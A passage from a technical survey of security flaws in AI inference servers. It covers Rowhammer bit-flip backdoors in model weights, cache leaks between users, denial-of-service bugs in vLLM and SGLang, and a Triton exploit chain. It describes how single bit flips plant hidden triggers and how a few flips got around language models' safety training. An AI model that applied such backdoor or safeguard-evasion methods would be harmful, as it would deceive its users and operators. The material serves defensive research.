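| VGG-19 | 83.56% | 13.46% | 74.90% |
| ResNet-50 | 84.97% | 58.21% | 84.93% |
| Vision Transformer | 93.64% | 0.09% | 92.78% |

The Vision Transformer still had an accuracy of 88.54% after every first-layer weight was overwritten with small values. Neural networks can tolerate random damage to many weights if the damage to each is small. An attacker who wants to break a model therefore needs some control over the values, while one who wants to stay hidden can change many weights without greatly reducing accuracy.

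### How few bits are enough

The best evidence on very small changes comes from attacks that flip bits with Rowhammer. Rowhammer is a hardware fault, so updating PyTorch or vLLM would not remove it. The results still matter for software security, because an attacker who used a software flaw to overwrite a single chosen byte could make the same changes.

OneFlip, described by Li, Meng and colleagues in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (2025), is a real version of the cat-and-dog backdoor. It searches a classifier's last layer for a positive weight that a single bit flip can raise above 1. It avoids the first exponent bit, because flipping it would break the model, and the mantissa, where a flip usually changes the weight too little. It also discards any weight whose change noticeably lowers accuracy on a set of 1,024 clean pictures. It searches for a trigger, a faint pattern that strongly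 activates the input to the chosen weight, only after choosing the bit. Earlier methods usually chose the trigger first and had to change many bits to make it work.

On average across four image datasets, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen label 99.6% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 0.06 percentage points. An older method, adapted to the same 32-bit models, needed more than 2,000 bit flips. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li, Luo and Zeng, 2025) extended the idea to quantized models, which store weights as small integers to save memory. This backdoor worked 98.9% of the time, with no average loss of accuracy.

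OneFlip attacked models in a computer's main memory. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first Rowhammer attack on the memory of a separate NVIDIA graphics card. They examined four sections of memory on an A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out, and found eight cells that would flip. The search took about 30 hours per section. They found no such cells on an A100 or a laptop RTX 3080.

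The team then attacked five image classifiers with 16-bit weights, using four of the eight cells. It could not choose which weight to change, so it moved the model's memory by a random distance and tried again, up to 50 times. This took about half an hour per model. Two of the cells lined up with the first exponent bit of a weight. In the 16-bit format, flipping that bit turns 0.5 into 32,768. In the worst attempt, one flip cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.02%. The other two cells lined up with mantissa bits and never lowered ResNet50's accuracy below 80.24%. After only eight attempts with one of the exponent-bit cells, the average model had lost more than 99% of its accuracy.

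Both attacks require a program on the same machine as the model. OneFlip's attacker also needs a copy of the weights, which is easy to get for a public model. GPUHammer's attacker must share the card's memory with the victim, and NVIDIA's option to divide a card into separate partitions prevents this. Lin and colleagues had also turned off error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits that let the memory repair a single flipped bit. Turning ECC on slowed AI programs by 3% to 10% and used about 6.5% of the memory, which seems reasonable on a shared card.

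However, ECC no longer looks sufficient. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) accessed the critical cells more intensively and caused 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA cards with ECC off, compared with GPUHammer's 16. With so many flips, two or three sometimes land in the same protected block. ECC can detect two but not repair them, and it may miss three or "correct" them wrongly. With ECC on, an A6000 suffered about one unrepairable error per hour, and each one disabled the card until it was reset. The team also gained higher privileges on the machine despite ECC. They informed NVIDIA on April 29, 2026, and NVIDIA asked them to wait until August 25, when it planned to publish a security notice.

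Language models are sensitive to small changes too, even though they have billions of weights:

- *SBFA* (2025) reports that a single flip can reduce the accuracy of several language models to almost zero.
- *BitFlipScope* (2025) cites an attack that took an 8-bit version of Llama 3 8B from 67.3% to 0% with three flips.
- *TFL* (2026) cites another in which fewer than 25 flips got around models' safety training.
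- *Asking Forever* (2026) used 25 flips to make two models prolong their conversations with users, which raises the operator's costs.
- *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) uses flips to make models generate text without stopping.

Finding a critical bit is often easier than flipping it. *ROBBIN* (2026) points out that many studies assume an attacker can flip any bit, although only about 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable to Rowhammer and their positions vary between chips. An attacker exploiting a software flaw that allows writes to any address, like those in llama.cpp's RPC server, would not have this limitation.

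### Weights as data and as code

A processor treats weights as data, which it reads and multiplies but never executes. Yet weights determine what a model does much as code determines what an ordinary program does, and changing one can add a behaviour that no programmer wrote. Operating systems have long protected code by checking signatures and making its memory read-only. Weights often get less protection because they are stored with ordinary data.

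There is a good case for protecting weights in the same way. A server that only answers requests doesn't need to change its weights, so it could treat any write to them as an error. Each weight also has one correct value, so the server can check it against a trusted copy. This makes weights easier to protect than scores or the KV cache, which change constantly.

Control-flow integrity can reject a jump into the middle of a function because such a jump is wrong in any run of the program, but there is no similar rule for weights. A range check would catch a weight of 1.7 × 10^38 but miss the backdoor, because a weight of 1 is as normal as a weight of 0.5. Catching both requires an exact comparison, which must cover gigabytes of numbers. Some servers also change weights on purpose, for example to switch adapters or install a newly trained version, so they need a way to authorise those changes.

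Protecting the weights but not the code would also leave models open to attack. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, disrupted models by flipping one bit in the code that runs them. The known defences did not detect the change because they check the model, not that code. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, did something similar on a GPU by taking over the card's page tables. They changed a single branch in the copy of NVIDIA's cuBLAS library in the card's memory, and models' accuracy fell from as much as 80% to zero. The weights were intact, so comparing them with the originals would not have revealed the attack.

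### Checking the file and checking the memory

The most common check on weights is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. If any bit of the file changes, the hash will almost certainly change too. A hash alone is of little use if an attacker can replace both the file and the published hash, so publishers can sign the hash. *Sentry* (2025) describes Sigstore, a system in which publishers prove their identity through an existing online account and a public log records each signature. Users can then check who signed a model and whether it has changed since.

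A signed list of hashes works well against tampering between the publisher and the user. *BadEngram* (2026) tested one on a full-size model. The check passed the original, rejected an altered version and correctly identified the six tensors the attack had changed. It would not have caught a model that was malicious when its publisher signed it, or a change made after the check.

Publishers also have to sign everything that affects the model's behaviour. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), they often sign the weights but leave out templates and settings, which an attacker can change freely. Signing the whole package and checking the signature when the model runs would have prevented the attack in that study. This adds little overhead, because the extra files are tiny compared with the weights.

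A harder problem is that weights can change after the file is checked. A server typically reads the file, checks it, copies the weights to the GPU and then uses that copy for days or weeks. The check does not detect later changes to the copy. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) proposes a check for KServe, a system for running models on clusters, and acknowledges this problem. This check runs once, at start-up. The server then gets read-only access to the files, but another container that shares its storage could still alter them before the server loads them.

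*BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) exploits this gap on an Intel processor whose built-in GPU shares the computer's main memory. The attack program waited until the server had loaded and compiled the model, then paused the server and moved selected weights to memory cells known to flip. It paused the server again just before the first answer to flip the bits. The backdoor worked 88.9% of the time on average across three image classifiers, each at two levels of precision, and accuracy on ordinary pictures averaged 86.3%. A hash check during loading would not have detected the attack, because the bits flipped later. However, the attacker had unusual power. On Linux, a program can normally pause only processes that belong to the same user, and an attacker with that access may have easier ways to interfere with a server.

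Making the weights' memory read-only stops ordinary writes, including those from a buffer overflow, and GPUs already support it. It does not stop Rowhammer, which flips bits without any instruction writing to them. It also fails if the attacker can change the page tables that record which memory is read-only, as in GPUBreach.

Operators can also repeat the hash check while the model is running, but speed is the main obstacle. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that hashing a 100-gigabyte model on a CPU can take several minutes, and proposes hashing it on the GPU, where the weights already are. Repeated checks don't catch a change immediately, but they limit how long it can last. If a check fails, reloading the model from a verified file removes the damage. The checking program should be separate from the server, since an attacker who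 can overwrite the weights might otherwise overwrite the expected hash too.

Continuous checks would leave much less time for tampering to go unnoticed. *SILK* (2026) proposes attaching authentication codes to weights, intermediate values and the KV cache as they move through memory. Smaller protected blocks need more codes, which add memory traffic, but larger blocks require the chip to process more data before it can verify any of it. SILK is designed for specialised chips, so it offers little to someone running vLLM on an ordinary GPU today.

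Regularly testing a model on questions with known answers takes far fewer resources, and any operator can do it. These tests would quickly reveal a model whose accuracy had fallen to 0.02%, but they would almost certainly miss OneFlip, whose effect on ordinary pictures is smaller than the usual variation between test sets.

Scores and other values that the server calculates for each request have no trusted copy to compare against. Data-flow integrity, a defence from general software research, tracks which instruction last wrote each value and stops the program if that instruction should not have written it. This could have caught the overwrite in Malheur, but not a bit flipped by Rowhammer. The other option is to verify the calculation itself. Running the model twice doubles the computation, so *TensorCommitments* (2026) has the server produce a cryptographic record of its work, which a checker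 can use to audit selected layers without rerunning the model. Tampering in a layer the checker skips may go unnoticed.

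## Crashes, stalls and corrupted answers on shared servers

An inference server processes many users' requests at the same time and in the same memory, so one request can delay the others, crash the server for everyone, or change someone else's answer. Interfering with requests in these ways can be much easier than changing a model's weights, which requires the attacker to first find a way to write to the server's memory.

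### What users share

A GPU that generates text for one person spends most of its time fetching weights from memory. Once it has fetched them, it can use them for dozens of other requests in little extra time. Inference servers therefore use batching, which combines several requests into one calculation. The scheduler chooses a new batch at every step, so a new request can join as soon as another finishes. Batching saves a lot of money, but a request that crashes the calculation also ends every other request in the batch.

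The scheduler also has to fit every request's KV cache into the GPU's memory. *Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the cache at about 400 kilobytes per token for OPT-13B, a medium-sized language model, so a 2,000-token conversation takes up 800 megabytes. vLLM divides the cache into blocks and keeps a table of which blocks belong to which request. When a request ends, its blocks go to another request. Servers usually leave the old contents in place until new data overwrites them, because erasing them takes time.

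Servers deliberately let some requests share blocks. A model has to process the whole prompt before it writes anything, a stage called prefill. *Powering the agents*, by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that also hosts models, notes that each new message in a conversation arrives with the entire history, most of which the server has already processed. Prefix caching keeps the results, so the server only has to process the new text. Two users can share blocks if their prompts start with the same words, such as an application's standing instructions. Cloudflare's *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models* describes extending this sharing across a whole cluster with tools such as LMCache, the cache server whose pickle flaw let strangers run code.

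Prefix sharing can reveal information even when it works as designed. Promptfoo's *LLM Prefix Cache Reconstruction* describes an attacker who sends guesses at another user's prompt and times the responses. If the first token arrives unusually fast, the server already had that text in its cache, so somebody else has probably sent it. vLLM lets operators limit sharing to requests that carry the same secret value.

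Customers with different adapters can share a batch too, because they all use the same base model. The scheduler must then keep an accurate list of which adapters are in memory.

### Malformed input and exhausted memory

The simplest way to stop a shared server is to send it a malformed request that it fails to reject. vLLM has an optional feature that accepts embeddings, the numbers that represent tokens inside a model, in place of text. A client can send them as a sparse tensor, which lists only the nonzero values and their positions. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026), vLLM did not check these positions, and PyTorch leaves its own check off by default. A position outside the tensor could crash the server or exhaust its resources. The flaw affected versions from 0.10.2 until the fix in 0.13.0. Fixes of this kind are straightforward because the server can reject every request with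 an invalid position without blocking legitimate ones.

Other requests are correctly formed but make the server use too much memory. *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) describes such a flaw in vLLM's support for Nemotron-VL, a family of models that read pictures (CVE-2026-116177). An attacker could use up the server's memory without a password. The flaw affected versions 0.10.2 to 0.24.x. Ferris's article appeared on October 26, but *Release v0.28.0* shows that vLLM was already three versions past the fix by late August, so operators who update regularly were probably safe before they heard of the problem.

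LMDeploy had a similar flaw in a proxy between the machines that process prompts and those that write answers. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-137657* (2026) explains that anyone who could reach the proxy could exhaust its memory without logging in. It lists versions 0.9.0 to 0.18.0 as affected and gives a severity score of 7.5. That range includes version 0.16.0, which removed LMDeploy's pickle flaw.

Memory limits are harder to set than format checks because some honest users send long videos and large pictures. A low limit blocks their requests, while a high one may still let an attacker fill the memory by sending several requests at once.

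An attacker can also use up the server's time. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2012* describes a flaw in vLLM (CVE-2025-62426) that let any authenticated user make the API server break a very long text into tokens inside its event loop, which handles all connections in turn. Everyone else had to wait until the server finished processing the text. Doing this work in a separate process would have delayed far fewer people. The advisory links to the fix.

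### Fuzzing with overlapping requests

Some crashes depend on how requests overlap, so checking each request separately cannot prevent them. One example involves speculative decoding, in which a fast method guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks the guesses. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234* explains that a certain series of requests and cancellations could make vLLM's checking step produce a token outside the model's vocabulary. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-54234*, this crashed the worker process and cut off every other user until the process restarted. vLLM 0.24.0 fixed the flaw.

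Fuzzers for AI frameworks usually vary a single file or function call, so they are unlikely to find such problems. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRIEF, a fuzzer that varies the traffic instead. Its test input is a request trace, a timed list of events in which clients send requests, wait, cancel or disconnect.

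GRIEF starts with a few traces and mutates them. It can retime, add, remove or change events, or join parts of different traces. It can also make the part of one trace that fills the cache coincide with the busiest part of another. After each run, it checks delays, failed requests, memory use and, where the server reports them, changes to cache blocks. It keeps the traces that produced something unusual and mutates them further.

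Crashes and long delays are easy to detect, but a wrong answer is not, since a language model may word its answer differently each time. GRIEF therefore sends the same prompt in different traffic and compares the answers. If they differ, it replays the trace with the model's random choices turned off and asks the server for log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each possible token. At the first token that differs, it calculates

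Δ = (log-probability of the replayed token) − (log-probability of the original token),

using the probabilities from the replay. If the original token was among the likeliest candidates and Δ is below a set tolerance, GRIEF dismisses the difference as harmless. Otherwise it reports a fault.

For example, suppose the original answer had "eight" where the replay had "seven". If the replay gave "seven" a probability of 41% and "eight" 40%, Δ is about 0.02, and a tiny rounding difference could have changed which word was chosen. If it gave "seven" 98% and "eight" 0.01%, Δ is about 9.2. The model would hardly ever produce "eight" from the same data, so something probably changed the data in the original run.

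Zhao and colleagues tested vLLM and SGLang for eight hours each on a single NVIDIA H100, using a very small language model with half a billion weights. The table shows their findings.

| Type of failure | vLLM | SGLang | Total | Confirmed by developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted state or broken isolation | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Severe slowdown | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Crash or hang | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
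| Sum | 8 | 5 | 13 | 10 |

The paper reports 15 potential vulnerabilities in its text but 13 in its table. Both counts include 10 confirmed vulnerabilities, two of which have CVE numbers, so the two missing from the table must be unconfirmed. The paper does not explain the difference.

### One client against eight

In the slowdown case, eight clients sent ordinary requests to vLLM while a ninth repeatedly sent a valid but resource-intensive request. The ninth client never had more than one request in progress. The table shows how long the other eight waited for the first token of an answer.

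| Period | Requests served | Median wait | Wait at the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3,618 | 12.1 milliseconds | 26.8 milliseconds |
| During (47 minutes) | 16 | 18.8 seconds | 30.7 seconds |
| After | 3,552 | 12.2 milliseconds | 23.4 milliseconds |

The median wait rose about 1,550-fold, which understates the harm because it covers only the 16 requests that received a first token. The server reported no errors, so an operator who monitored only crashes and error messages would not have noticed the delay.

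The slow request gave vLLM's engine core much more CPU work for every token, and the operating system kept interrupting the engine core to run other programs. The GPU sat idle in the meantime. Schedulers have ways to deal with the long queues that commonly form behind slow requests on shared servers, but a fairer scheduler would not have solved this problem, because the scheduler is part of the engine core and stops whenever the engine core does.

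This case is probably CVE-2026-9540. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-9540* (2026) describes a denial of service in the same version of vLLM, 0.19.0, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-9540* (2026) credits the user who also reported GRIEF's other CVE. The original report, Zyz3366's *Soumettre #814645* (2026), notes that vLLM already limited the settings involved, but that permitted values were enough to block other customers. In May 2026 the developers had not yet accepted a proposed fix. The entry's CVSS rating lists the effect on availability as low, which seems inconsistent with 16 answers in 47 minutes.

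GRIEF found the SGLang crash in about two minutes, after fewer than 200 test runs. The trace that caused it contained 53 valid events. The crash required a nearly full KV cache, prompts of very different lengths, simultaneous requests for the main model and two adapters, and a burst of requests for one of the adapters. SGLang handled each condition separately, but together they made the scheduler's list of active adapters differ from the adapters actually in memory, and the server stopped when a later check found the mismatch. Replaying the trace crashed a fresh server in about ten seconds.

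The server kept answering requests normally for a while before it stopped, so its logs gave little indication of the cause. Because GRIEF records the whole trace, developers can instead replay it and remove events until they find the ones that caused the failure.

Both tests used the half-billion-weight model on one GPU. Zhao and colleagues argue that the failures are more worrying because they occurred under such a light load, when the server had capacity to spare. That is convincing for the crash, which came from faulty bookkeeping. The slowdown may be less extreme with a large model, because each token takes longer on the GPU and the extra work on the main processor adds proportionally less delay. Large services also spread customers over many servers and limit how much each customer can send. The tests don't show how much these measures would help.

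### Fluent answers that are wrong

To test for contamination, Zhao and colleagues gave school mathematics problems with known answers to a larger model, Qwen3-8B, which has eight billion weights. They ran the problems ten times in each of three settings: alone, alongside an ordinary request, and alongside a request designed to trigger a fault in vLLM's KV cache.

In one problem, a woman receives 24 baby outfits from a friend, twice as many at a party, and 15 from her mother. The correct total is 87. The model got this right when the problem was run alone, but when it ran alongside the triggering request, the model left out the first 24 and answered 63 in all ten trials. In another problem, it first gave a wrong total of 3,200 trees, then worked out the correct total of 1,240, and the contradiction made the rest of its answer confused. In a third, it found the right answer but kept checking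 it until it reached the length limit, and the grading program picked up the wrong number. The answers were well written, so a user would have had little reason to doubt them. The paper gives no overall rate for such errors.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the errors to old cache data from other requests, but this is now in doubt. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) shows that the CVE record still recommended a patch in spring 2026. GCVE's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026), updated in August, marks the flaw as disputed, notes that the patch did not fix it, and quotes a harmless explanation. vLLM groups requests differently depending on when they arrive, and it may use different GPU routines for groups of different sizes. These routines add numbers in different orders and so round them slightly differently. If two words are almost equally likely, the rounding can change which one the model picks, and therefore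 the rest of the answer.

Some of the paper's evidence fits this explanation. When the team replaced the text of the triggering request with two unrelated texts, each wrong answer stayed exactly the same. Data leaking from that request should have changed with its text, whereas rounding depends on how requests are grouped. Old data from an earlier request could also have stayed the same, however. In the problem about baby outfits, the correct and incorrect answers first differ where one has "24 times 2" and the other "24 multiplied by 2". A rounding difference could easily change which of two such similar phrases the model produces.

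There is also evidence for a real fault. Ordinary simultaneous requests did not change the answers, the paper lists all seven isolation failures as confirmed by developers, and GRIEF's log-probability check is meant to exclude near-ties. vLLM has a setting that makes its calculations independent of how it groups requests. Repeating the experiment with it on would do much to settle the question, but the paper reports no such test. OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) still listed the flaw as disputed on October 28, with a severity score of 2.9.

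### The leak at Cloudflare

The evidence that cached data can pass between users is much stronger. From August 27 to September 9, 2026, the language model GLM-5.3 on Cloudflare's hosting service gave 155 answers that contained data from other customers' requests. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) attributes the leak to a mismatch in the model's configuration that triggered a bug in SGLang.

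Cloudflare ran prefill on one group of GPUs, generated answers on another, and copied the KV cache between them. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus*, explains how the second group came to read data left over from earlier requests. The model was set to accept prompts of up to 1,048,576 tokens, but the prefill GPUs had cache space for only 681,280. Cloudflare knew this and expected SGLang to reject longer prompts with an error. SGLang marked them as rejected and replaced each with a one-token placeholder, but then let the request continue. The prefill GPUs wrote a single page of cache, and the second group read all the pages reserved for the original prompt, including those that still held the old data.

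Customers received fluent answers with the usual success code. Cloudflare's pre-launch tests had not checked whether answers were correct, according to Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026). Someone had reported the SGLang bug in July, but only as a cause of nonsense output. Gadi Evron of the security company Knostic reported the leak on September 8. Cloudflare declared an incident the next day, reproduced the leak within 25 minutes, and fixed it the same day by enlarging the cache space and patching SGLang. It found no evidence that anyone had deliberately exploited the bug.

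SGLang's developers then described a wider group of faults they call "distributed use-after-free". If a user cancels a request while one machine is still sending its cache to another, the late data can be written to memory that is now assigned to a different request. Cornelißen reports that standard configurations with separate prefill machines had been affected since early 2025. Cloudflare recommends SGLang 0.5.22 or later, although some fixes are only in 0.5.23. SGLang can also compare checksums of the cache from before and after the transfer. This option is off by default because it slows the server, and it does not yet work with every type of model.

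A cache can also return the wrong data even when no memory has been reused. According to Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in vLLM*, older versions of vLLM identified cached images by a hash of their pixels, without their dimensions. Two images of different shapes could therefore have the same hash, and the server could use the cached results for one when a user had sent the other.

### Contamination as a data-flow attack

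A data-flow attack only has to change the data a program computes with, which does not require memory corruption. At Cloudflare, the program leaked data by using KV cache pages that belonged to someone else. Every read stayed inside the memory reserved for the cache, so bounds checks and memory-safe languages would not have prevented the leak.

Contamination is less clearly an attack. In the classic example of the file server WU-FTPD, the attackers chose which value to overwrite and what to put there. Zhao and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot choose the victim, see the server's internal state or decide what the wrong answer will be. Such an attacker could not make a bank's chatbot approve a particular payment, but making a rival's service unreliable doesn't require that much control.

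Deliberate contamination can therefore reasonably count as a weak data-flow attack. The leak at Cloudflare was the same kind of fault but, as far as anyone knows, involved no attacker. If rounding explains CVE-2026-7141, that case was not contamination.

An attacker who already controls the inference server can contaminate answers much more precisely. Shi and colleagues used a known code-execution flaw in vLLM versions before 0.8.0 to replace the function that looks up each request's cache blocks. The GPU still ran only its normal routines, but the new function always gave them the first request's blocks. When two test users introduced themselves as Alice and Bob, the model greeted both as Alice.

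Data-flow integrity, the defence that tracks which instruction last wrote each value, would not necessarily detect any of this. The same instruction writes cache blocks for every user, so the defence would also need to track whose data the instruction was writing.

### GIFT

Shi and colleagues designed GIFT to track that. They assume that attackers may take over the inference server, so GIFT puts a small, separate monitor program in charge of the GPU. The monitor has about 5,600 lines of code and runs in its own virtual machine.

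GIFT relies on the fact that an inference server mostly moves users' data around without needing to decrypt it. Each user's device turns the prompt into tokens and encrypts them with that user's key. The server schedules and batches the encrypted tokens as usual. The monitor decrypts them just before they go to the GPU, then encrypts each result with its owner's key before returning it. An attacker who reads the server's memory finds only encrypted text.

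Data must be unencrypted on the GPU, so the monitor records who owns each section of memory. Every GPU routine has a rule for how ownership passes from its input to its output. For example, one common routine adds the same set of model weights to every row of a table, where each row belongs to one user. Its rule assigns each output row to the owner of the matching input row. If the server requests a calculation that would mix two users' data or read memory with no recorded owner, the monitor blocks it before it starts.

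Earlier methods tracked every number separately and slowed GPU programs by a factor of 2.5 to 5.7. GIFT needs only one record per row. For a table with B rows of H numbers, Shi and colleagues report that tracking this routine takes 2B + 1 operations instead of 7BH. With 32 rows of 5,120 numbers, that is 65 operations instead of more than 1.1 million. The monitor does this work on the main processor while the GPU runs earlier calculations, so it causes little delay.

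On a machine with NVIDIA A800 GPUs, GIFT reduced the number of tokens processed per second by at most 4.1% with vLLM and 2.3% with DistServe, a research system that separates prefill from generation. A stronger version, GIFT-CC, uses hardware that encrypts memory to also protect users from the company that runs the server. It reduced throughput by up to 6.7% on a single H100, or 10.7% with speculative decoding. Most of the 10.7% came from NVIDIA's encryption hardware. The tests used models with 13 to 72 billion weights, which makes them more realistic than GRIEF's. A loss of about 4% seems acceptable for a service that handles medical or legal documents.

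GIFT should stop a leak like Cloudflare's, because the leftover pages would still be marked as belonging to other customers. Shi and colleagues did not test this case or any transfers between machines. Their requirement that private data have only one owner also appears to rule out sharing cached prompts between users, so a service that relies on such sharing could slow down more than their tests suggest.

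Setting up GIFT takes skilled work. Developers wrote the ownership rules for 29 families of GPU routines partly by hand and used an automated tool to check them against the code. If a routine's source code is unavailable, they have to infer the rule from its behaviour, which may leave gaps in the protection. Users' devices must also do some of the processing, and any feature that changes the text on the server needs extra work. The system still depends on NVIDIA's driver being secure. Shi and colleagues consider the driver stable, citing its lack of public CVEs over the past decade, but the GPUBreach attack exploited memory errors in it.

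GIFT does not try to prevent denial of service, so it would not have helped with the slowdown or the crash that GRIEF found. It also does not cover timing attacks, such as guessing another user's prompt from how quickly the first token arrives. Nor does it check that answers are correct, because Shi and colleagues assume that users will notice badly degraded ones. That assumption is reasonable for gibberish, but a user who asks for a total and receives a neatly explained 63 instead of 87 may well believe it.

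## Why flaws stay hidden in large modular AI systems

A model's configuration and a bug in SGLang together caused the leak at Cloudflare. Neither looked on its own like a way to read other customers' data.

A common argument holds that systems built from many parts are especially prone to flaws like this. It has three premises:

- A system with more parts contains more flaws.
- More parts also means more interfaces, the points where one part uses another, and therefore more places where developers rely on something that nobody has guaranteed.
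- Nobody reviews the whole system, so the resulting flaws stay hidden.

Each premise is partly true, but the number of parts is a poor guide to how much danger a system is in.

### Do more parts mean more flaws?

In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) provide the best available measurement of scale. They listed the jobs that software does in an AI system, from collecting training data to answering requests, and used a language model to suggest open-source projects for each job. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as an AI lab's engineering blog, showed that someone used it in production, which left 48 projects.

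| Item counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Projects | 48 |
| Packages that the projects list as direct dependencies | 4,664 |
| Packages after following dependencies of dependencies | 11,508 |
| Lines of code in the 48 projects | 82.6 million |
| Further lines of code in the packages they bring in | 309 million |

The total is about 392 million lines. For every line in a project that an operator chooses, nearly four more come with it.

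To get these figures, Cesarano and Monperrus ran each project's package manager, the tool that downloads the packages a program needs. It reads the project's list of dependencies, then each dependency's own list, and so on until it finds no new packages. They then counted the lines of code with a program that skips comments, blank lines, generated code and bundled copies of other projects.

For C and C++ programs, the survey covers only direct dependencies. It also omits links that exist only while a program runs, such as a program's use of a GPU driver. The survey is therefore least complete for compiled libraries and drivers, where the danger of memory corruption is greatest.

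For most operators, however, the total of 82.6 million lines is far too high. A company that only runs a finished model does not need tools for labelling data or training models. About 51 million of those lines are in shared infrastructure, such as software that manages containers and collects logs, and much of that code never handles a user's request.

Even an exact count of lines of code would be a weak measure of risk. The flaw in Llama Stack was a single call to an unsafe function, and none of the flaws Xiao and colleagues found was in the code that computes a neural network.

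A simple calculation shows what the number of parts can and cannot tell an operator. Suppose that each package has a 0.1% chance of containing a serious undiscovered flaw, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n packages has such a flaw is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^n.

If each package independently had a 0.1% chance of containing a flaw, the chance of at least one flaw would be 4.7% in a stack of 48 packages and 99.999% in a stack of 11,508. Even at 0.01% per package, the larger stack would have a 68% chance of containing a flaw. It is therefore reasonable to assume that a stack of this size has serious flaws that nobody has found.

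But an attacker needs a flaw in code that their data can reach. If only 50 of the packages handle outsiders' data, the chance that at least one of them has a flaw is 4.9% at the original rate. Operators can reduce the number of exposed packages without removing any, for example by turning off features they don't use.

Whether modularity hides flaws also depends on what the system is compared with. A server that accepts pictures needs a decoder, whether its developers write one or import it. Writing everything themselves would probably create more flaws, and fewer outsiders would be looking for them. The main drawback of imported libraries is that they often include unwanted features. For example, the video library used by vLLM came with a JPEG 2000 decoder that few operators are likely to have wanted, and a flaw in it let attackers take over servers.

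### How quickly interfaces multiply

A system with n components has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of components, so doubling the number of components roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Ten components make 45 pairs, and 20 make 190. The 48 projects make 1,128 pairs, and the 11,508 packages make about 66 million.

Large systems are workable only because most pairs of packages never interact. A library that decodes sound, for example, doesn't interact with one that draws charts for a monitoring page. If each of the 11,508 packages used ten others directly, there would be 115,080 links, or 0.17% of the possible pairs. Doubling the number of packages would then only double the number of links. Developers arrange software in layers partly to limit these links.

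But dependency lists miss some connections. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that an adapter works properly only with the exact model it was trained on, and a search index only with the model that produced its entries. No package manager records these requirements, so an operator can update one component without the other. The system then keeps running and gives plausible but worse answers.

Their examples mostly concern quality, but undeclared connections can also cause vulnerabilities. Two parts of a program can affect each other through shared memory or a shared setting even if neither calls the other. Some failures require a combination of more than two factors, like the SGLang crash that occurred only when several unusual conditions coincided. The formula for pairs overestimates the number of ordinary connections and omits these larger combinations.

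### A private name in NVIDIA Triton

NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server runs models from many frameworks, using a separate module, called a backend, for each. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, published by the cloud security company Wiz on August 4, 2025, describes an attack on the Python backend, which runs models written in Python and does some of the work for other backends.

The Python backend uses one process to handle requests and another to load and run the model. The two processes exchange data through shared memory, a region that more than one process can open by name. This is much faster than sending copies.

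Triton also lets clients pass data through shared memory. A client can put its input in a region of its own and give Triton the region's name. Triton then reads the input from there and can write the output to another region, which avoids sending large tensors over the network.

Wiz showed that an attacker could use the clients' feature to get into the backend's private region:

1. The attacker sends a very large request. The backend runs out of shared memory and returns an error message that includes the full name of its private region.
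2. The attacker gives Triton that name, as a client would for its own region. Triton accepts it, because it does not check whether the region belongs to a client or to Triton itself.
3. The attacker sends further requests that use the region for input and output, and so reads and overwrites the backend's private data.

That data includes pointers and the messages that the two processes send each other. Wiz explained in general terms how an attacker without a password could corrupt them to run code on the server, but withheld the details.

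The backend was safe only if outsiders never learned the region's name. The feature that let clients register regions also depended on them never registering one that belonged to Triton. The software enforced neither condition. Checking who owned the region would have protected it better than keeping its name secret, since a secret name can leak in other ways.

The public records describe the flaws separately. OSV's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025) describes an out-of-bounds write that might allow remote code execution. stack.watch's *NVIDIA Triton Server Python Backend Shared Memory Overflow Info Disclosure* (2025) covers the leaked name, CVE-2025-23320, and rates it as a serious threat to confidentiality but no threat to correctness or availability. SecurityWeek reports that CVE-2025-23334, rated medium, can also disclose information. CVSS scores each flaw on its own, so an operator who read only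 the entry for the leak would not learn that it was the first step in a takeover.

Wiz reported the chain on May 15, 2025, and NVIDIA fixed it in version 25.07, which it announced on August 4. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* lists another remote code execution flaw and another case of memory corruption in the same backend, both fixed in version 25.08.

### A check that PyTorch stopped making

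One company was responsible for both halves of the Triton flaw. In vLLM, a similar mismatch arose between two separate projects.

The flaw involved sparse tensors, which vLLM accepts as embeddings. A sparse tensor lists only the nonzero values and their positions. To convert one into an ordinary tensor, a program reserves a buffer for all the positions, fills it with zeros, and writes each listed value into its place. If a listed position is beyond the end of the tensor and the program doesn't check for this first, it writes outside the buffer.

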